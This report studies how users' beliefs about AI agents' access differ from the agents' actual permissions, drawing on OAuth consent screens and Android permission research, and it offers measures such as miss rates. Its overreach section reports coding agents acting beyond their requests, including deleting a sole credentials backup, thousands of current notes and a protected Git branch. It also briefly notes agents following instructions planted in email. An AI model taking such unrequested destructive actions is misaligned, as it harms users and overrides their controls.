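# Measuring the gap between what users think AI agents can access and what they can access

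## What the gap is and how it can be expressed as a number

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions through tools, such as reading mail, editing files or running commands. Unlike a chatbot without tools, an agent can act on its mistakes, for example by sending a bad answer to the user's employer. What an agent can do depends on its access, meaning the permissions, credentials and connections it works with. Users have beliefs about that access, for example that the agent can see their calendar but can't see their bank account or send anything. They rely on these beliefs when they decide what to delegate, which files to leave on the machine and how closely to watch the agent. Users can overestimate or underestimate an agent's access, and researchers can measure how wrong they are.

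### How an agent comes by its access

Linking an account is the most visible way to give an agent access. The user signs in to a service such as Google, and a consent screen lists the permissions the agent's maker requests. These come in large bundles called OAuth scopes, named after the common standard for linking accounts. In Google's list of Gmail scopes, one lets an app view the user's messages and settings, a wider one adds writing and sending, and the widest adds permanent deletion that skips the trash. A few narrower scopes apply only while a Gmail add-on is running. No scope covers just one thread, sender or month, so an agent that has to read mail in the background gets access to the whole mailbox.

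Some connections offer even less choice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells administrators that a Google connector shared among a company's staff has "no scopes to choose" and that anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read whatever the linked account can see. Anthropic recommends linking a separate account that starts out empty. The agent can then reach whatever people later share with that account, which no consent screen will show.

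Agents that run on a personal computer can also get access through the user's own file permissions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, starts in a folder, and in its manual mode it asks before its file tools read or write anywhere else. Anthropic's documentation describes this boundary as a permission prompt, though users could easily mistake it for a hard limit. The documentation adds that a shell command, once the user approves it, can write anywhere the user's account can. Users can turn on a sandbox, which the operating system enforces around shell commands, but it does not cover the agent's built-in tool for reading files. *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* (2026), from the University of Vermont, calls the assumption that the sandbox restricts everything Claude reads "the most common mistake". This is a support desk's judgement without a count to back it, but it describes a specific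 false belief about access among users careful enough to have turned on a sandbox.

A folder of code often contains keys and passwords for other systems, and an agent that can read those files can use them. An agent can also gain access through a logged-in browser. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, examined an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and noted that its browser tool may inherit whatever sessions are open at the time, such as email, a bank or a company intranet. The agent could therefore reach a bank account that the user never granted it access to, because the user was still logged in.

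Users may also miss what tools can do in combination, even if they correctly understand each one. For example, a tool that reads local files and a tool that operates a browser may each look reasonable alone, but Jin and colleagues note that together they can upload the files to an outside service.

Permissions were easier for users to manage with phone apps than they are with AI agents. According to *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), permissions granted at installation depend on knowing in advance what an app will need, and prompts during use suit phones because an app uses only a few resources while it runs. An agent, however, may need several pieces of personal data to answer one request.

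Access also changes after the user has formed a view of it. Anthropic told users in an early help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, that the link did not support creating or modifying emails and calendar events. According to the current page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can send, reply to and forward mail, and create, update and delete events. Tom's Guide reported the new ability to send in *Claude can now send Gmail emails*. By default Claude asks before sending, except in an automatic mode where a model's check replaces most of the questions. Anthropic warns that this check can miss risky actions. Someone who read the early page correctly when linking an account and never looked again would now be wrong about what Claude can do.

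Old permissions can also persist. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way to revoke a folder permission inside the app. New sessions started without the permission, but reopening an old session restored it. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, they found no permission policy to set, and the agent opened Gmail without asking for approval. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode had required their approval for actions of that kind, so the correct answer to what ChatGPT could do with a user's mail depended on the mode.

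### Actual, believed and intended access

Jin and colleagues illustrate these distinctions with a user who asks OpenClaw to reply to one email. To the user, the task concerns a single message, but an agent deployed with broad privileges may also be able to reach the rest of the mailbox, the contacts, the calendar, local files, preferences from earlier sessions and messages from other connected channels. Even if the reply quotes none of this, the data can reveal whom the user writes to, how often and at what hours. Each part of the example matches a documented feature of a real product, but the example is an illustration, not a measurement.

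Actual access is everything the agent can technically read, change or do with its permissions, credentials and connections. In the example, that is the mailbox, the calendar and all the rest. An approval prompt lets the user allow or deny one action, but it does not remove the agent's access.

Believed access is what the user thinks the agent can read, change or do. Our email user may think the agent can access only one message, or the whole mailbox but not the calendar. Unrecognised access is actual access that the user does not know about. Wrongly assumed access is what the user thinks the agent can access but it cannot.

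Intended access is what the user wants the agent to be able to reach for the task, which in this example is one message and perhaps the thread it belongs to. It differs from believed access whenever a user knowingly accepts a grant that is too wide because the service offers nothing narrower. Such a user has granted more access than they wanted but is not mistaken about what the agent can reach.

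*Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) analyses 30 episodes that users of coding agents reported publicly, including cases of both errors. In a case of unrecognised access, a user did not know that the software placed their sign-in email address in the model's context, and the address ended up in ten of their commits, the saved records of changes to code. In reports of wrongly assumed access, users of the desktop version of OpenAI's Codex had chosen full access with no approval questions and had authorised particular deletions, but a hidden setting for the individual task blocked the deletions.

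A written instruction changes only some of these quantities. One user of Google's Gemini CLI told the agent, in effect, to leave recent files alone, delete only old ones and show the list first. The agent deleted thousands of current notes. A commenter said the unpunctuated instruction could be misread, and Yan treats the case as partly a matter of ambiguity. Even if the instruction was ambiguous, it expressed intended access and probably shaped believed access, but it didn't change actual access because no mechanism enforced it.

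Yan also uses the word "gap", for the distance between the boundary a person relied on and the enforcement that public evidence could establish. This is close to the difference between believed and actual access, though it covers controls as well as powers. In some episodes the user misunderstood what a control covered or did not know of a capability, while in others the user understood the control and it failed. One developer had written rules against deleting Git branches (parallel lines of work on the same code), and the tool's own listing showed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. This counts as an error when believed access is compared with actual access, even though the user was not necessarily careless. A high error score for a product may therefore be evidence of bad software more than of uninformed users.

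### Overreach without any mistaken belief

Much of the harm people worry about can happen even when users have no false beliefs about what an agent can access. Overreach occurs when an agent does something beyond what the user's task called for, whether or not it had technical access. It often happens well within the access that the user knowingly granted.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often coding agents take overeager actions on harmless requests. An action is overeager if it lies outside what the request authorised, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes something or reads from a sensitive place on a list the researchers fixed beforehand. Across products and models, the share of runs with such an action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two pieces of trash, two project files,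 and an old backup with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code deleted all five files, and three of the four products tested destroyed the backup. The definition doesn't include what the user believed the agent could access, and a user who knew every permission the agent held would still have lost the credentials.

A user's belief about an agent's access can also be false without any consequence. For example, an agent may have full access to a calendar without its user knowing, but never open it.

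A user's mistaken belief about an agent's access and the agent's misbehaviour need different remedies. Better disclosure can correct the belief, but it will not make an agent stop at the two pieces of trash. Narrower permissions or a better-behaved model can do that, whatever the user believes. The two problems are connected, because a user who does not know that the agent can delete the backup has no reason to copy it somewhere safe first. Finding out how often this connection does real damage requires measuring beliefs separately from behaviour.

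### Two error rates

Suppose a researcher draws up a list of things an agent might be able to do and asks a user to mark the ones it can do. Call the whole list U. A is the set of items on the list that the agent can in fact do, its actual access, and B is the set that the user marks, the believed access. Vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set, and "A minus B" means the items that are in A but not in B. Then

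miss rate = |A minus B| / |A|

false-alarm rate = |B minus A| / |U minus A|

The miss rate is the number of things the user doesn't realise the agent can access, divided by the total number it can access. The false-alarm rate is the number of things the user wrongly thinks the agent can access, divided by the total number it cannot access.

In an invented example based on the request to answer one email, the list has ten items and the agent can do eight of them.

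| Item | Can the agent do it? | Does the user think so? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message that needs a reply | yes | yes | 1 |
| Read all older mail | yes | yes | 1 |
| Read the contacts | yes | yes | 1 |
| Save a draft | yes | yes | 1 |
| Read the calendar | yes | no | 1 |
| Read files in the documents folder | yes | no | 1 |
| Send mail | yes | no | 5 |
| Delete mail | yes | no | 5 |
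| Read text messages on the phone | no | yes | – |
| Make a bank payment | no | no | – |

The user names five items, and the agent can access four of them. The user misses four of the eight items the agent can access, so the miss rate is 4/8, or 50%. The user also wrongly names one of the two items the agent can't access, so the false-alarm rate is 1/2, also 50%.

Four out of five right is a poor result here. Someone who marked the list by tossing a coin would also average 50% on both rates. A person who marks each item at random with probability p has an expected miss rate of 1 − p and an expected false-alarm rate of p, which always add up to 100%. A user's answers contain information about the agent only to the extent that the two rates total less than 100%. Both rates are needed, because a user who thinks the agent can do everything has a miss rate of zero and would appear to have perfect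 knowledge if the miss rate were the only measure.

So far every item has counted the same, which is wrong for most purposes. Failing to realise that an agent can send mail in your name is more serious than failing to realise that it can read your calendar. A weighted miss rate accounts for this. Each accessible item gets a weight for severity, and the rate is the total weight of the missed items divided by the total weight of all accessible items. In the table, sending and deleting mail have a weight of 5 each and the other six accessible items have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 16. The user misses both heavy items and two light ones, so the weighted miss rate is 12/16, or 75%. A second user who missed four light items would score 4/16, or 25%, although the plain miss rate is 50% for both users.

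The weights are a judgement, and reasonable people will differ on them. Google sorts its Gmail scopes by sensitivity, and it puts permission to view a user's messages in its most restricted class and permission only to send mail one class lower, which is the opposite of the ranking in the table. If the researcher swaps the weights of "read all older mail" and "send mail" to match Google's order, the first user's weighted miss rate drops from 75% to 50%, even though the user's answers are the same. Readers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a study that reports only a weighted figure. It is better to fix the weights before collecting answers and to report the plain rate beside the weighted one.

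The choice of list items also affects both rates. Suppose the researcher splits "read all older mail", which our user gets right, into inbox, sent mail, archive and spam, and the user gets all four right. There are now 11 accessible items, the user still misses four, and the miss rate falls to 36%. Or suppose the researcher adds eight far-fetched items that no one would mark, such as starting the user's car. The false-alarm rate falls from 50% to 10%. If the agent can do everything on the list, the false-alarm rate is undefined because its denominator is zero. Miss rates from two studies are comparable only if their lists divide the agent's powers into items in roughly the same way.

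### What different kinds of evidence capture

The formulas need two inputs, a set of beliefs and a set of facts. Most existing research on how people understand permissions was not designed to provide either, so how directly its findings relate to the gap depends on what data the researchers collected.

The easiest measure to collect is people's own rating of how well they understand their agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners who use agents. Of these, 73.0% judged that they fully understood how their agents behave, and only 0.9% reported no understanding. In earlier interviews with 18 practitioners, almost half had described their understanding as partial or absent. The researchers caution that self-assessed understanding typically exceeds actual understanding. Such ratings measure confidence, and they can't be used to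 calculate a miss rate because they don't cover specific items that the agent can or cannot reach. A researcher who also has a miss rate could use them to find people who are both confident and wrong.

Comprehension questions come closer to measuring the gap, because an answer can be wrong. Windl, Schlegel and Mayer (2024), in *Exploring Users' Mental Models and Privacy Concerns During Interconnected Interactions*, studied people's mental models of phones connected to other devices, such as televisions and thermostats. A mental model is the working picture a person uses to predict how a system will behave. The researchers asked 120 people to explain in their own words which privacy risks arise, where and how they arise, and who is responsible for protecting the data. Three of the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The top score required a person to name at least two of the parties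 involved and fully grasp the risks, and about 12% received it. The most common score was 3. The same people had rated their familiarity with most of the apps above 80 on a 100-point scale. Levels of concern did not differ significantly between high and low scorers.

Free answers like these show how deep a user's mental model is, but people may not think to write down everything they know. A checklist like the one in the worked example produces B directly, but it can also suggest answers. A user who had never considered the calendar may tick it because it is listed.

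People's decisions when an agent asks for approval are usually a poor guide to what they believe it can do. In a separate experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group had first set standing rules, which are decisions made in advance for a whole class of actions. In that group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, 133 of them after the participant approved a prompt describing the action. These participants may have been inattentive or in a hurry, may not have minded, or may not have noticed that the action went beyond the task. About the only explanation the design rules out, at least for anyone who read the prompt, is that they did not know the agent could take the action.

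Usage logs provide evidence of actual access, A, because they record what an agent did. They are good for finding differences between what a screen displays and how the software behaves. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" and watched it create an email draft without asking. The record of the tool call in the browser had a tag marking approval as not required. But a log gives only a lower limit on actual access. If a month of entries shows that the agent never opened the calendar, it may lack access or may not have had a reason to open it. Completing A therefore also requires inspecting the permissions themselves, and B has to come from asking the user.

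## Phone app permissions: attention, understanding and surprise

Smartphones are a good place to start measuring mistaken beliefs about access because a phone's operating system has a fixed list of permissions, and researchers can look up which ones an app holds. Between 2011 and 2014, several research groups asked Android users what their apps could access and checked their answers. Permission requests now work differently, but researchers have kept finding some of the same mistakes.

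In 2011, Android users had to accept every permission an app requested or cancel the installation. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and each app's developer chose which ones to request. Users saw the list of requested permissions after pressing "Download". Each entry had a large category heading, such as "Phone calls", above a smaller label, such as "Read phone state and identity".

### Attention at installation

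A permission screen protects users only if they notice it, understand it, believe it, care about the risk and act on it. Researchers who study warnings treat these as steps in a sequence, where a failure at one step makes the later ones irrelevant. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested attention, comprehension and behaviour. It left out belief and motivation because most people had already failed at attention or comprehension.

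The researchers first surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside apps, about what they had looked at before their last download. From a list of possible answers, 17.5% chose permissions. People may exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers then watched 25 others install a coupon app on their own phones in a coffee shop. Once a participant had passed the permission page, an interviewer asked what had been on it. The researchers excluded one person who had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four (17%) had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know that it did.

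The two figures match closely, which is reassuring, but the second represents only four people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 37%. Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it, which may reflect habituation, the decline in a person's response to a warning after repeated exposure. Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh (2013) timed participants in a laboratory for *Privacy as Part of the App Decision-Making Process* and found that they viewed the permissions display for only 3.19 seconds on average.

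### Comprehension and how to score it

In the survey, Felt and colleagues showed each person three permission warnings drawn at random from a set of 11. Each warning was followed by four actions, and respondents ticked those the permission would let an app perform, or chose "none of these" or "I don't know". An answer counted as correct only if it included every action the permission allowed and no others. Of the 302 people who answered all three questions, eight (2.6%) got all three right. On average, people got 21% of the questions right.

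This scoring is harsh. Someone who judged each of the 12 boxes correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get all three questions right only about 7% of the time. In the survey, 53% of answers included at least one correct choice. Readers can also use the published counts for each box to calculate a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each question, if they treat "I don't know" as ticking nothing.

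| Permission label | Allowed actions among the four | Fully correct answers | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar events | 1 | 46% | 47% | 10% |
| Read SMS or MMS (first version) | 1 | 31% | 44% | 22% |
| Read contact data | 2 | 13% | 59% | 8% |
| Read phone state and identity | 2 | 5% | 65% | 28% |

The rows for text messages and contacts show how much the scoring rule matters. In both, the two error rates add up to about 66%, so people's answers were about equally informative. Yet 31% of people were fully correct on text messages and only 13% on contacts. The contacts permission also let an app read the call history, which few people knew, and missing that one box made the whole answer wrong. For "Read phone state and identity" the two rates total over 90%, close to the 100% expected from random ticking.

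Many of the false alarms seem to come from the category headings, which were in larger type than the labels. The permission to call phone numbers directly appeared under "Services that cost you money". Nearly as many people thought it would let an app charge purchases to their credit card (32%) as thought it would let an app place calls (35%).

The researchers also had to correct an error in their answer key. The camera permission was supposed to cover only taking new photos and videos, but they later discovered that any Android app could view or edit the photo library without any permission. Researchers studying AI agents could easily make the same mistake if they relied on documentation to determine what an agent can access.

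Felt and colleagues came closer to measuring the gap in a laboratory study. Each participant picked an app they had recently used on their own phone, read its permissions aloud and explained them. The interviewer then asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, clarifying if necessary that the question was about what the app could do, whether or not it ever did. Nine of the 25 participants answered correctly. Four had chosen apps that could send texts, and three of them said the app couldn't, a miss rate of 75%. Of the 21 whose apps could not send texts, 11 said the app could, a false-alarm rate of 52%. The miss rate is based on only four people, and answers overall did not differ significantly from guessing, even though participants had just read the correct information on their own screens.

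Several participants raised false alarms because they reasoned that network access or "Phone calls" must include texting. To rule this out, they would have needed to know that Android had a separate permission for sending texts and that it was missing from the list. One participant with some experience developing Android apps made the same mistake, and said he didn't know whether the permissions were so fine-grained. Users therefore need to know the complete set of permissions to learn much from an app's list about what it can't do.

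In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked for details in the interviews, five of 25 participants could describe a case. Two of those five had explained permissions very badly, so people sometimes act on a warning they have misread. Only two of the 25 had paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and ever cancelled an installation because of them.

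### The surprise score

If most people don't read the permission list, they probably guess from an app's purpose what it can access. In *Expectation and Purpose*, Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012) measured how accurate such guesses are. They studied the 100 most downloaded Android apps and four kinds of data: the phone's unique ID, the contact list, precise location from GPS and approximate location from the network. They used TaintDroid, a tool that tracks sensitive data as an app handles it, to find out what the apps did with this data and why. This produced 134 pairs, each made up of an app and one kind of data it accessed.

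They then recruited 179 Android users on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. For each pair, 20 people read the app's store description, looked at screenshots and said whether they would expect the app to access that data. The surprise score of an access is the share of people who did not expect it:

surprise score = people who did not expect the access / people asked

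Only one person in 20 expected an app called Brightest Flashlight to use their network location, so the surprise score is 19/20, or 95%. Its use of GPS scored 90%, and its use of the phone's ID scored 95%. Eighty percent did not expect the music app Pandora to access their contacts.

The miss rate is calculated for one person across many items, while the surprise score is calculated for one item across many people. If everyone answers about the same items, the average surprise score equals the average miss rate. For the three flashlight accesses, both averages are 93%. The surprise score identifies which access a disclosure needs to explain. But Lin and colleagues asked only about data that the apps did access, so their results can't measure false alarms. With only 20 answers per pair, one person's answer changes the score by five percentage points.

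People who had used an app before were not significantly better at predicting what data it accessed than people who hadn't, so use alone evidently taught them little about what the app did out of sight.

Participants also rated how comfortable they were with each access, from −2 to +2. Average comfort was lower for accesses that fewer people expected, and the correlation was very strong (r = 0.91). Even after learning that an access took place, many could not work out the reason. When an app used the phone's ID only for advertising or market analysis, 22% guessed the purpose correctly and 58% had no idea.

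The researchers told a separate group of 20 people per pair the purpose before asking them to rate their comfort. Average comfort was higher in this group for all four kinds of data, for example 0.47 compared with −0.10 for the phone's ID and 0.66 compared with 0.16 for contacts. The differences were largest where people who weren't told the purpose had suspected a worse one. Comfort with a dictionary app's use of location was −0.83 without the explanation and 0.80 among people told that the app used it to show which words people nearby were looking up.

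These results concern how users felt, and a more comfortable user isn't necessarily better informed. The stated purposes came from researchers who had analysed the apps, but a false, pleasant reason from a developer might well have raised comfort just as much.

### A week of real access

*Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) studied people's everyday phone use rather than their answers to hypothetical questions. The researchers modified Android to record every time an app used a permission, and lent the modified phones to 36 people, who used them in place of their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. About 75% came when the user had no visible sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off. Android showed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps usually got the location in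 other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

The researchers focused on 12 sensitive permissions, including those for location, text messages and browser history. When an app used one of them, the phone sometimes took a screenshot. At the end of the week, participants looked at 10 to 15 of their screenshots and said what they had been doing. They then chose from five options what they thought the app had been accessing. After choosing, they saw the answer and said how far they had expected it and whether they would have prevented it.

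With five options, random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants were right 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% when it was in the background. They would have blocked 149 of the 423 requests (35%), including 29% of those from visible apps and 43% of those from apps in the background. Of the 36 participants, 30 wanted to block at least one request. For just over half of the requests they wanted to block, participants thought the app didn't need the data to do its job. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

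The 35% is evidence about intended access, meaning what users want an app to reach, and users may want to block access they already knew about. It is also a share of the requests the researchers showed people, which they chose to cover a variety of apps and permissions, so people wouldn't necessarily object to 35% of all the requests on their phones. Some might also have changed their minds if they had known the reason for a request, as Lin and colleagues found with the dictionary app.

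A record of events can also reveal misjudgements that a list of permissions can't. A user may know that an app can read their location but not how often it does. Campus Technology's *People are Shocked — Shocked! — When They Learn Just How Much Mobile Data* (2015) reported on a Carnegie Mellon University field study in which one participant responded to a count of accesses with "4,182 (times) — are you kidding me?"

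### Requests during use and the misunderstandings that remained

Since iOS 6 in 2012, iPhones have asked users to approve access while they are using an app, and Android made the same change with version 6.0 in 2015. Users can now refuse one kind of access and keep the app, and seeing the request in the middle of a task may help them understand the reason for it. Wijesekera and colleagues had doubted that asking only once would be enough. Someone might share their location with a map app to find a street, then be surprised that the app keeps reading it with the screen off. Asking every time was also impractical, because apps used the 12 sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour.

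The new requests also contained less information than the old list. Both systems group related permissions, and Android shows the same sentence for every permission in a group. *SCOPE* (2026) notes that Android developers still can't change this wording, although Google encourages them to explain their reasons on a separate screen first.

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, showed 359 Android and iPhone users four of these requests each and asked what an app could do after the user agreed. Scoring was all-or-nothing, as in the 2011 survey, and only 6.1% got all four right. We can't tell from this result whether understanding has improved since 2011, because the questions were different and half the respondents had iPhones.

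Android's request to "make and manage phone calls" also gave the app a unique ID number that can be used to track the phone, and about 76% of respondents missed this. Two thirds did not realise that access to contacts let an Android app save new ones. Across both systems, 37% made the opposite mistake, thinking that permission to use the camera let an app look through existing photos. That would have been correct on Android in 2011, when any app could do so.

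Respondents did much better on a question about iPhone location permissions, which let users allow an app access always or only while using it. About 83% understood that "always" included times when the app was in the background. Shen and colleagues contrast this with a 2013 study, done before the choice existed, in which only 17% knew that apps in the background might have the same abilities as apps on the screen. The studies had different participants, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of offering the choice. Still, seeing a narrower option next to a wider one plausibly helps people notice how much the wider one allows.

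Apple requires developers to write a reason for each permission request, which appears inside the system's own dialog. More than half of the iPhone users (54.7%) did not know that the developer had written it, and most of these thought it came from the system. A stated purpose can reassure people, as the dictionary example showed, so users may trust a developer's unchecked statement because they think it is Apple's.

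Some Android users misunderstood when an app would ask for permission. Apps built for older versions of Android received all their permissions at installation, even on newer phones. Shen and colleagues collected settings from 4,636 phones in 2018 and found at least one such app on 61.8% of them. When they showed Android users the installation notice for one of these apps, 38.3% expected the app to ask again later. Google has since tightened its rules for new apps and updates, and Android 10 and later versions prompt users to review an old app's permissions when they first open it.

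Users can undo a mistaken permission grant in their phone's settings, but few check them. Shen and colleagues interviewed 20 people, two of whom regularly reviewed their permissions. When the others opened the settings during the interview, five quickly found access they had not expected. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023), 57.9% of users had never removed a permission, because they saw no reason to, did not know how or had never thought of it.

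Some evidence suggests that understanding affects decisions. In another survey, Shen and colleagues asked 1,200 people to allow or deny requests from invented apps, then tested whether they understood the permissions. Among Android users, 74% of those who understood the location permission had allowed it, compared with 83% of those who did not. There was a similar difference for calendar requests on both systems, but no significant difference for contacts requests. The researchers did not control who understood the permissions, so the differences may arise because cautious people learn more about permissions.

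### Tests of redesigned disclosures

Lin and colleagues used their surprise scores to design a new permission screen. It listed only the more sensitive kinds of data and the purpose of each access, in plain words, with the most surprising first. Each line also showed the share of users who had been surprised, with a warning sign if this was more than half. They tested the design on five apps, showing the new screen to 20 people per app and Android's own screen to another 20. Average accuracy on questions about which data the app used was 91% with the new screen and 67% with Android's, and for most of the apps people spent less time reading the new screen.

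This is one of the few experiments in which a disclosure improved participants' scores on questions about access, but they could look back at the screen while answering. The questions also covered what the screen in front of them listed, and the new screen listed less. The experiment shows that people could read the new screen more accurately, but not that they remembered its contents a week later or better understood everything the app could do.

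Kelley and colleagues tested whether better information changes which app people choose. They designed a short checklist called Privacy Facts, which showed which of eight types of information an app collected and whether it used advertising and analytics. The checklist appeared between the description and the reviews on the app's store page, so people saw it before deciding to download. In an online experiment, 366 participants chose between two similar apps in each of six categories, where one app asked for fewer permissions. Some participants saw the checklist, others saw Android's usual permissions screen after pressing "Download", and the rest saw Android's usual permissions on the store page. The table gives the share who chose the app with fewer permissions.

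| Type of app | Privacy Facts | Usual screen | Usual permissions on store page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word game | 61% | 41% | 50% |
| Nutrition | 73% | 56% | 73% |
| Twitter | 53% | 25% | 35% |
| Document scanning | 60% | 73% | 63% |
| Music | 29% | 18% | 23% |
| Flight tracking | 35% | 41% | 37% |

The checklist made people more likely to choose the app that requested fewer permissions in four of the six categories, and less likely in the other two. Moving the usual permissions display to the store page produced part of the increase for word games and Twitter apps and all of it for nutrition apps, so the benefit came partly from timing and partly from the clearer format. Brand and ratings also strongly influenced choices. One of the music apps was a well-known brand with 50 million downloads, and even with the checklist only 29% of people chose the music app with fewer permissions.

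These are choices, so they can't be converted into a miss rate. A person may pick the app that requests fewer permissions because its checklist has fewer ticks, without remembering what the ticks meant. Someone who understands the checklist may still prefer the famous brand.

Apple adopted a similar idea in December 2020, when it began requiring privacy labels on the store pages of new and updated apps. Balash, Ali and colleagues surveyed 1,505 people in January 2023 and found that many of the details on these labels made apps seem riskier to them. This suggests that the labels affect people's opinions, but people can come to see an app as riskier without knowing any more about what it can access.

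### Which methods work for agents

Several of these methods need little adaptation for AI agents. Instead of asking users whether an app on their phone can send texts without their knowledge, a researcher can ask whether their agent can send email without asking them, then check the answer on the same account. Surprise scores work for any list of accesses that the researcher has confirmed, as long as the list also includes some things the agent can't do, so that false alarms show up.

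Wijesekera and colleagues' method is particularly suitable for studying agents because many agents already log the tools they use. A researcher could pick actions from the log, remind the user what they had asked for at the time, and have them guess what the agent did before revealing it. The phone researchers waited until the end of the week to ask their questions because they worried that asking sooner would make people think about security and change their behaviour. In *A Large Scale Study of Users Behaviors, Expectations and Engagement with Android*, Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) instead surveyed 1,719 people about their permission decisions as they made them over 30 days. This relies less on memory but risks changing people's behaviour.

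The fixed list of permissions is much harder to apply to agents. A phone permission covers a particular set of functions, and the app's developer decides in advance what to use them for. An agent with permission to run commands chooses the commands after the user makes a request. A user could correctly tick "run commands" and have a miss rate of zero without realising that a command can upload a folder or delete a backup. The "make and manage phone calls" request had a smaller version of this problem, since one phrase covered several abilities and people missed the least obvious ones. Listing outcomes, such as "delete a file outside the project", makes more sense for agents, with a trial on a test account to check whether the agent can produce each one.

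Felt and colleagues recommended cutting Android's permissions to a number that users could look up and remember, so that users could tell which permissions were missing. There is no complete list of outcomes to shorten for an agent that can run commands, so any questionnaire can include only a sample of them. The researcher has to choose that sample before seeing how users answer.

The purpose of an agent's access is also hard to explain in advance, because it can change from task to task. The dictionary app used location for the same thing every time, so one sentence could explain it. An agent might read a calendar one day to book a dentist appointment and the next to work out who attended a meeting. An explanation written when the user connects the calendar would have to be vague enough to cover both.

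Phone researchers have proposed asking users for permission again only when circumstances change. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) describes a machine-learning model that infers such changes, and reports that the most useful clues were which app was on the screen and whether the requesting app was visible. These clues would reveal little about an agent that works mostly out of sight. Such an agent could look the same whether it searched a mailbox to answer the user's question or because of an instruction in a stranger's email. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to record each access with the user's request and what the agent had just read, and ask the user about all three together.

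## Account-linking consent screens: comparing memory with the record

Phone permissions mostly control data on one device. People also keep mail, calendars and files in online accounts, and an app can access these once the user links it to the account. The company that runs the account keeps a list of the linked apps and their permissions, so researchers can ask people what they remember linking and compare their answers with the list.

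### How linking an account works

Suppose a user wants Uber to find flight bookings in their Gmail and suggest a ride from the airport. OAuth lets the user allow this without giving Uber their Google password. It works in four steps:

1. Uber sends the user's browser to Google with a request that names the scopes it wants.
2. The user signs in to Google and sees a consent screen describing those scopes.
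3. If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to Uber with a temporary code.
4. Uber's servers exchange the code for an access token, a string of characters that they attach to every later request for data.

From then on, Uber's servers fetch mail directly from Google's, without the user seeing anything. Access tokens often expire quickly, but an app can also hold a longer-lasting refresh token and use it to get new access tokens without involving the user. *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026) reports that most providers let an app's access lapse only if the app hasn't used it for six months, and that on a few platforms it never lapses. An app that checks a mailbox every night would therefore keep its access until the user revoked it.

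### Scopes that cover more than the feature needs

Gmail has no permission scope that covers only flight confirmations, so Uber requests permission to view all of the user's messages and their email settings. Li and colleagues looked for similar mismatches in 62 apps that use Google accounts and judged that 50 of them (81%) requested more access than their features needed.

| App | Feature | Access requested | Access needed |
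|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Suggest rides for upcoming flights | All email and email settings | Flight details |
| Notability | Back up notes | See, edit, create and delete all Drive files | The same, for its own files only |
| Canvas | Attach documents to school assignments | See, edit, create and delete all Drive files | See Drive files |
| Doodle | Find a time for a meeting | See all calendars and edit all events | See free times and create events |

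The researchers inferred what each app needed from descriptions of its features, because they couldn't see most of the apps' code. They then examined 11 of the apps more closely. Canvas is open source, so they could confirm from its code that it only reads files, although it has permission to delete them. For closed-source apps, they could observe only what reached the user's device.

Li and colleagues mostly blame the providers' coarse scopes for the excess access. But developers may be responsible for some of it, because Google offers a calendar scope that shows only when a person is free or busy, which seems to cover much of what Doodle needs.

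Access can also last longer than a feature needs it. An ordinary token lets an app fetch data at any time, but seven of the 62 apps needed data only once, during set-up, and 36 needed it only when the user did something in the app. The other 19 needed it on a schedule.

Some users knowingly accept access that is too broad, so the apps' requests can't show how many people are mistaken about it.

### What people remembered and what Google's list showed

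Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, surveyed 432 people, 52% of whom recalled ever granting a third-party app access to their Google account. The researchers then invited back participants whose main Google account was their own, and 214 of them installed a browser extension that read Google's page of linked apps. The page listed at least one app for 143 of them (67%). These 143 people had a mean of six linked apps and a median of three, and one had 49. The oldest link had lasted 2,519 days, or almost seven years.

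Participants answered the first survey before they saw the list, so the list couldn't influence their answers. Of the 95 returning participants who had answered "no" or "unsure", 52 (55%) had a linked app. Subtracting these numbers from the published totals gives the rest of the comparison.

| Recalled granting an app access? | App on Google's list | No app on Google's list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
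| Yes | 91 | 28 | 119 |
| No or unsure | 52 | 43 | 95 |
| Total | 143 | 71 | 214 |

What people remembered often did not match the record. Of the people with a linked app, 36% did not recall granting access to one. Of those without a linked app, 39% said they had granted access at some time. These people may well have been right, because the question covered their whole past and they could have removed the app since.

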